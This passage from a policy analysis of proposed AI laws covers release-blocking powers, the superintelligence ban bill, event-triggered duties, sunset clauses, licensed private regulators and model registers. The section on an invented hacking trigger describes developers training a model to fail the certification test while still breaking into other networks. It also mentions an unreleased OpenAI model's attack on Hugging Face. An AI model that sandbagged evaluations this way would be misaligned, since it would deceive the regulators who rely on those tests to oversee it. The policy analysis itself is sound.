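Anthropic wants the government to have a stronger power over releases. On 10 June, two days before the ban on its own models, it asked Congress to require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay releases that pose a catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. It would therefore cover the invented laboratory from the earlier comparison of triggers, which California's law does not cover because the laboratory's revenue and largest training run are both too small. After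 the ban, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress is more cautious. Politico published the confidential text in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Commerce could hardly have met that standard with Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic has described. The standard might also keep officials from blocking a model that is dangerous if they have had only days to study it. Safety advocates called the bill too weak, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

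The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, rather than leave the decision to an agency or a judge. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban is also a capability trigger, and a broad one. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that existing systems already have the listed traits.

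Trahan also co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", instead of leaving it with the security services. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it. Under Conner's proposal, the government could still act almost as quickly as it did in June 2026, but a company in Anthropic's position could appeal.

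None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

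## Proposals for laws that adjust to new technology

If Congress passes an AI statute, it will have to decide how to keep the law up to date. The draft Great American AI Act relies on a three-year expiry date. Other proposals would create duties that take effect only if a particular event occurs, license private companies to set the technical rules, or make developers register their models so that the government learns of changes sooner.

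### Duties that wait for an event

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes that legislators pass laws now for several possible futures. Job losses from AI would trigger measures such as extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, while job growth would trigger others, such as better sick leave. Other duties would increase as models became more powerful. This removes the enactment lag, because legislators pass the rules before the event occurs.

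American unemployment law has worked this way since 1970. Under one of its current triggers, jobless people in a state can draw benefits for up to 13 extra weeks if the unemployment rate among insured workers has averaged at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its level in the same weeks of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in many states stayed high for so long that it no longer met the 120% test, so in December 2010 Congress let states compare it with three earlier years instead of two. The trigger relied on an exact official statistic, but Congress still had to change it because the slump lasted longer than the law's drafters had expected.

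A trigger for an AI ability is harder to write. Here is an invented clause on hacking:

> When the Office of Emergency Services certifies that an AI model has taken over the test network in Schedule 1 without human help in at least five of ten attempts, every large frontier developer must verify each customer's identity before giving them access to a model at least as capable as that one. This duty begins on the thirtieth day after certification.

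The clause gives the decision to a state office because developers would have a reason not to run the test, and a court might take months. But the office can certify only what it has tested, so another clause would have to give it access to new models. Officials who disliked the duty could also put off the test indefinitely unless the law set a deadline.

Developers could game the clause in at least two ways. They could take the test several times and submit only the lowest score. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts on average has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten, so a developer that submitted the lowest of three scores would escape the duty 42% of the time. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, the model's chance of falling short in a single test drops below 2%. Developers could also train the model to fail on this network but still break into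 others, which more attempts would not reveal.

Triggers tied to social effects are harder to game, but they take effect later and are vaguer. Official statistics would show that unemployment had risen, but not whether AI or a recession was the cause. Skladany also suggests restricting children's access to AI if it turns out to harm their education, but someone would have to decide when research had established that harm.

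OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made voluntary "if-then" pledges to add a particular safeguard if a model gains a particular ability. Skladany objects that such pledges do not cover every developer and carry no penalties. California's SB 53 partly addresses this objection by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but each company still chooses which abilities trigger safeguards and what those safeguards are. China's ministries require a new safety assessment when an AI companion reaches a million registered users. No legislature appears to have enacted a dormant duty like the one in the sample clause.

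### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer legislators to wait, but they recommend three devices for those who will not. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless its supporters can show that it deserves renewal. A sunrise clause delays a law until, for example, the agency responsible has staff who can understand what companies send it. A retrospective review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted, and legislators should specify in the statute who does the review, what they measure and what result leads to repeal. Sunset clauses and reviews can shorten revision lag, while a sunrise clause deliberately lengthens application lag.

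They give the American environmental impact statement as their example of a duty that persists without such a check. An average one may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet the Government Accountability Office found little information on what these analyses cost or achieve.

Expiry dates have had mixed results in other fields. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times. A major revision came only in June 2015, when Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The leak prompted Congress to use the expiry date as an occasion to act. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapse in 2004.

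Texas has had more success with a permanent commission, which since 1977 has reviewed state agencies before their legal authority runs out. The legislature has abolished dozens of agencies and changed many others. Texas has probably done better because the commission has its own staff to collect evidence and propose changes. But it normally reviews an agency only every 12 years.

Even three years is a long time in AI. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 64 times larger by the time Congress had to reconsider a compute threshold. The main weakness of an expiry date, though, is that a deadlocked legislature could let the law lapse, since opponents would only have to block its renewal instead of winning a majority to repeal it.

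Colorado's experience suggests that a deadline at least makes legislators act. As the start date of the state's first AI law approached, they postponed the law once and then replaced it. The European Commission proposed something close to a sunrise clause for the AI Act's high-risk duties, but EU legislators chose fixed dates. Legislatures have so far enacted only modest measures, such as the yearly review in SB 53 and the 2030 expiry of Colorado's period for companies to fix violations.

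### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes "regulatory markets", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants. For instance, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
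2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this.
3. Every developer must choose one of them, pay its fees and follow its technical rules.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

Hadfield expects competing regulators to attract investment and invent better ways of testing AI, which public agencies cannot easily afford to do. These regulators could also change a test without waiting for a legislature, which would shorten revision lag. The EU's law depended on a single standards body, which was late. If several regulators wrote technical rules at once, a law would depend less on any one body, so application lag might shrink too.

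The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them. Its rules need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. But FINRA has no competitors. London's AIM, a stock market for smaller companies, is closer to a market in supervision, because each listed company must retain an adviser to vouch for it and can choose among several that compete.

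Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by a licensed body could not be sued over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. California has enacted a much weaker scheme, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy, 2026).

| | Hadfield | Ball | California's SB 813 |
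|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The government | Each private body, through its own standards | The law does not say |
| What does a developer gain? | It avoids penalties | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | An audit that counts in court but does not settle the case |
| What happens to a lax private body? | It loses its licence | It loses its licence, and all its clients lose their protection | It can lose its official designation |

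#### The bargain over lawsuits

Ball argues that AI developers should be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, because AI is a basic technology like the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Without this protection, Ball argues, judges and juries who lack technical knowledge would write the first safety standards, one unpredictable case at a time. The protection would not apply to developers who were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so OpenAI could not have used it against a claim from Hugging Face. Ball also considers limiting it to incidents with less than $500 million in damage.

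This bargain disadvantages people who never agreed to it. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. The bargain also gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the most serious harms. In the earlier example of a possible $100 billion catastrophe, the developer's expected legal bill was only $1 million, so protection from it would not persuade the developer to pay for a $5 million safeguard.

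#### Choosing the laxest regulator

Private regulators that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball responds that companies have a reason to avoid lax regulators from the start, because if the government withdraws a regulator's licence for overlooking a danger in one company's model, its other clients lose their protection too.

Whether this works depends on how likely companies think a withdrawal is. Suppose the protection is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and a lax regulator costs $3 million a year less to satisfy than a strict one. The developer saves money with the lax one unless it thinks the chance of losing a year's protection is above 15%. A government that had never withdrawn a licence would struggle to convince developers that the risk was that high. Officials might also hesitate to withdraw the licence of a regulator that had certified most of the leading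 developers, because that would expose all of those developers to lawsuits at once.

Hadfield admits that companies may capture private regulators, but doubts that they are more likely to do so than with public ones, since politicians depend on campaign money and officials hope for jobs in industry. Unlike a public agency, a private regulator would lose all its business if it lost its licence. This reply is fair as long as the government can recognise a bad regulator, which the whole scheme depends on.

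#### What California enacted

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the plan, sponsored the bill. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have made courts presume that a certified developer had used reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Amendments removed this incentive to get certified. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A version from June 2026 still had a state commission that would write safety standards and review them every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission and requires a state agency only to publish criteria for choosing the assessors.

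The agency has until January 2028 to do this, almost sixteen months after Governor Newsom signed the law. SB 53, an ordinary statute, took effect three months after he signed it. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, nevertheless thinks California is moving too early, while national and international standards are still developing.

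Under SB 813, a company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An assessor may still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. Even nonprofit assessors can depend on the companies they examine. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

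Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). No legislature has enacted a full regulatory market or the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes.

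### Registers of models and agents

In July 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models. Before offering such a model in the country, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much computation and data it had used, where the data came from, how it had tested the model, and what abilities and risks it knew of. Registration would not require the model to pass any test. It would mainly shorten recognition lag, since a government cannot respond to a development it has not heard about.

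They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, which was then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, so Hooker's objection that nobody has shown where danger begins does not apply.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee is legally allowed to work. The government could then stop most legal sales of a model by suspending its registration, even if the developer was abroad. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". It would work poorly against a criminal who had downloaded the weights.

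Hadfield proposes a second register for AI agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to make money by selling kitchen equipment online, and it orders 5,000 blenders from a supplier and never pays. If the customer were a company, the supplier could look it up in a public register and find out where to serve a lawsuit. An agent's registration number would likewise let the supplier find a person or company responsible for it. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can, and that they would then have to hold assets or insurance.

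Parts of the model register already exist. China registers algorithms and chatbots, the EU requires developers to notify the Commission of models above its compute threshold, and New York will collect ownership statements from large developers. Biden's order, since revoked, came close to Hadfield's proposal but put no duty on buyers. No legislature appears to have created a register of agents or required buyers in general to check that a model is registered.

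The proposed model register would require developers to register a model only once they wanted to offer it to others. The government would therefore not have learned from the register about the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Biden's order was better in this respect because it covered even training that a company was still planning.

### Staff, delegation and certainty

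All these designs need public officials who understand AI well enough to decide whether a trigger has been met, judge whether an expiring rule worked, recognise a bad private regulator, or read what developers put in a register. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Dickinson and Frazier warn that audits and disclosures create only an appearance of oversight if the government does not also pay for people who can evaluate them. Colorado, for example, budgeted for less than half an employee.

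Most of the designs also move decisions away from elected legislators. American courts have long accepted this when an official only has to establish a fact. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to impose certain duties if he found that another country's tariffs were unfair. The Court has been stricter about giving power to private parties, and in 1936 it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. Ball's plan reduces this problem by letting developers choose whether to join. Hadfield's makes private rules compulsory, so it would need close public supervision of the kind FINRA has.

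Skladany argues that conditional laws also give companies more certainty, because developers can read the future rules in advance. But developers would not know when those rules would begin. Under the sample clause, a developer could either wait and have 30 days to build a system for checking customers' identities, or pay to build one early for a duty that might never start. A longer notice period would make planning easier, but it would also give criminals more time to use the new ability before the duty began.
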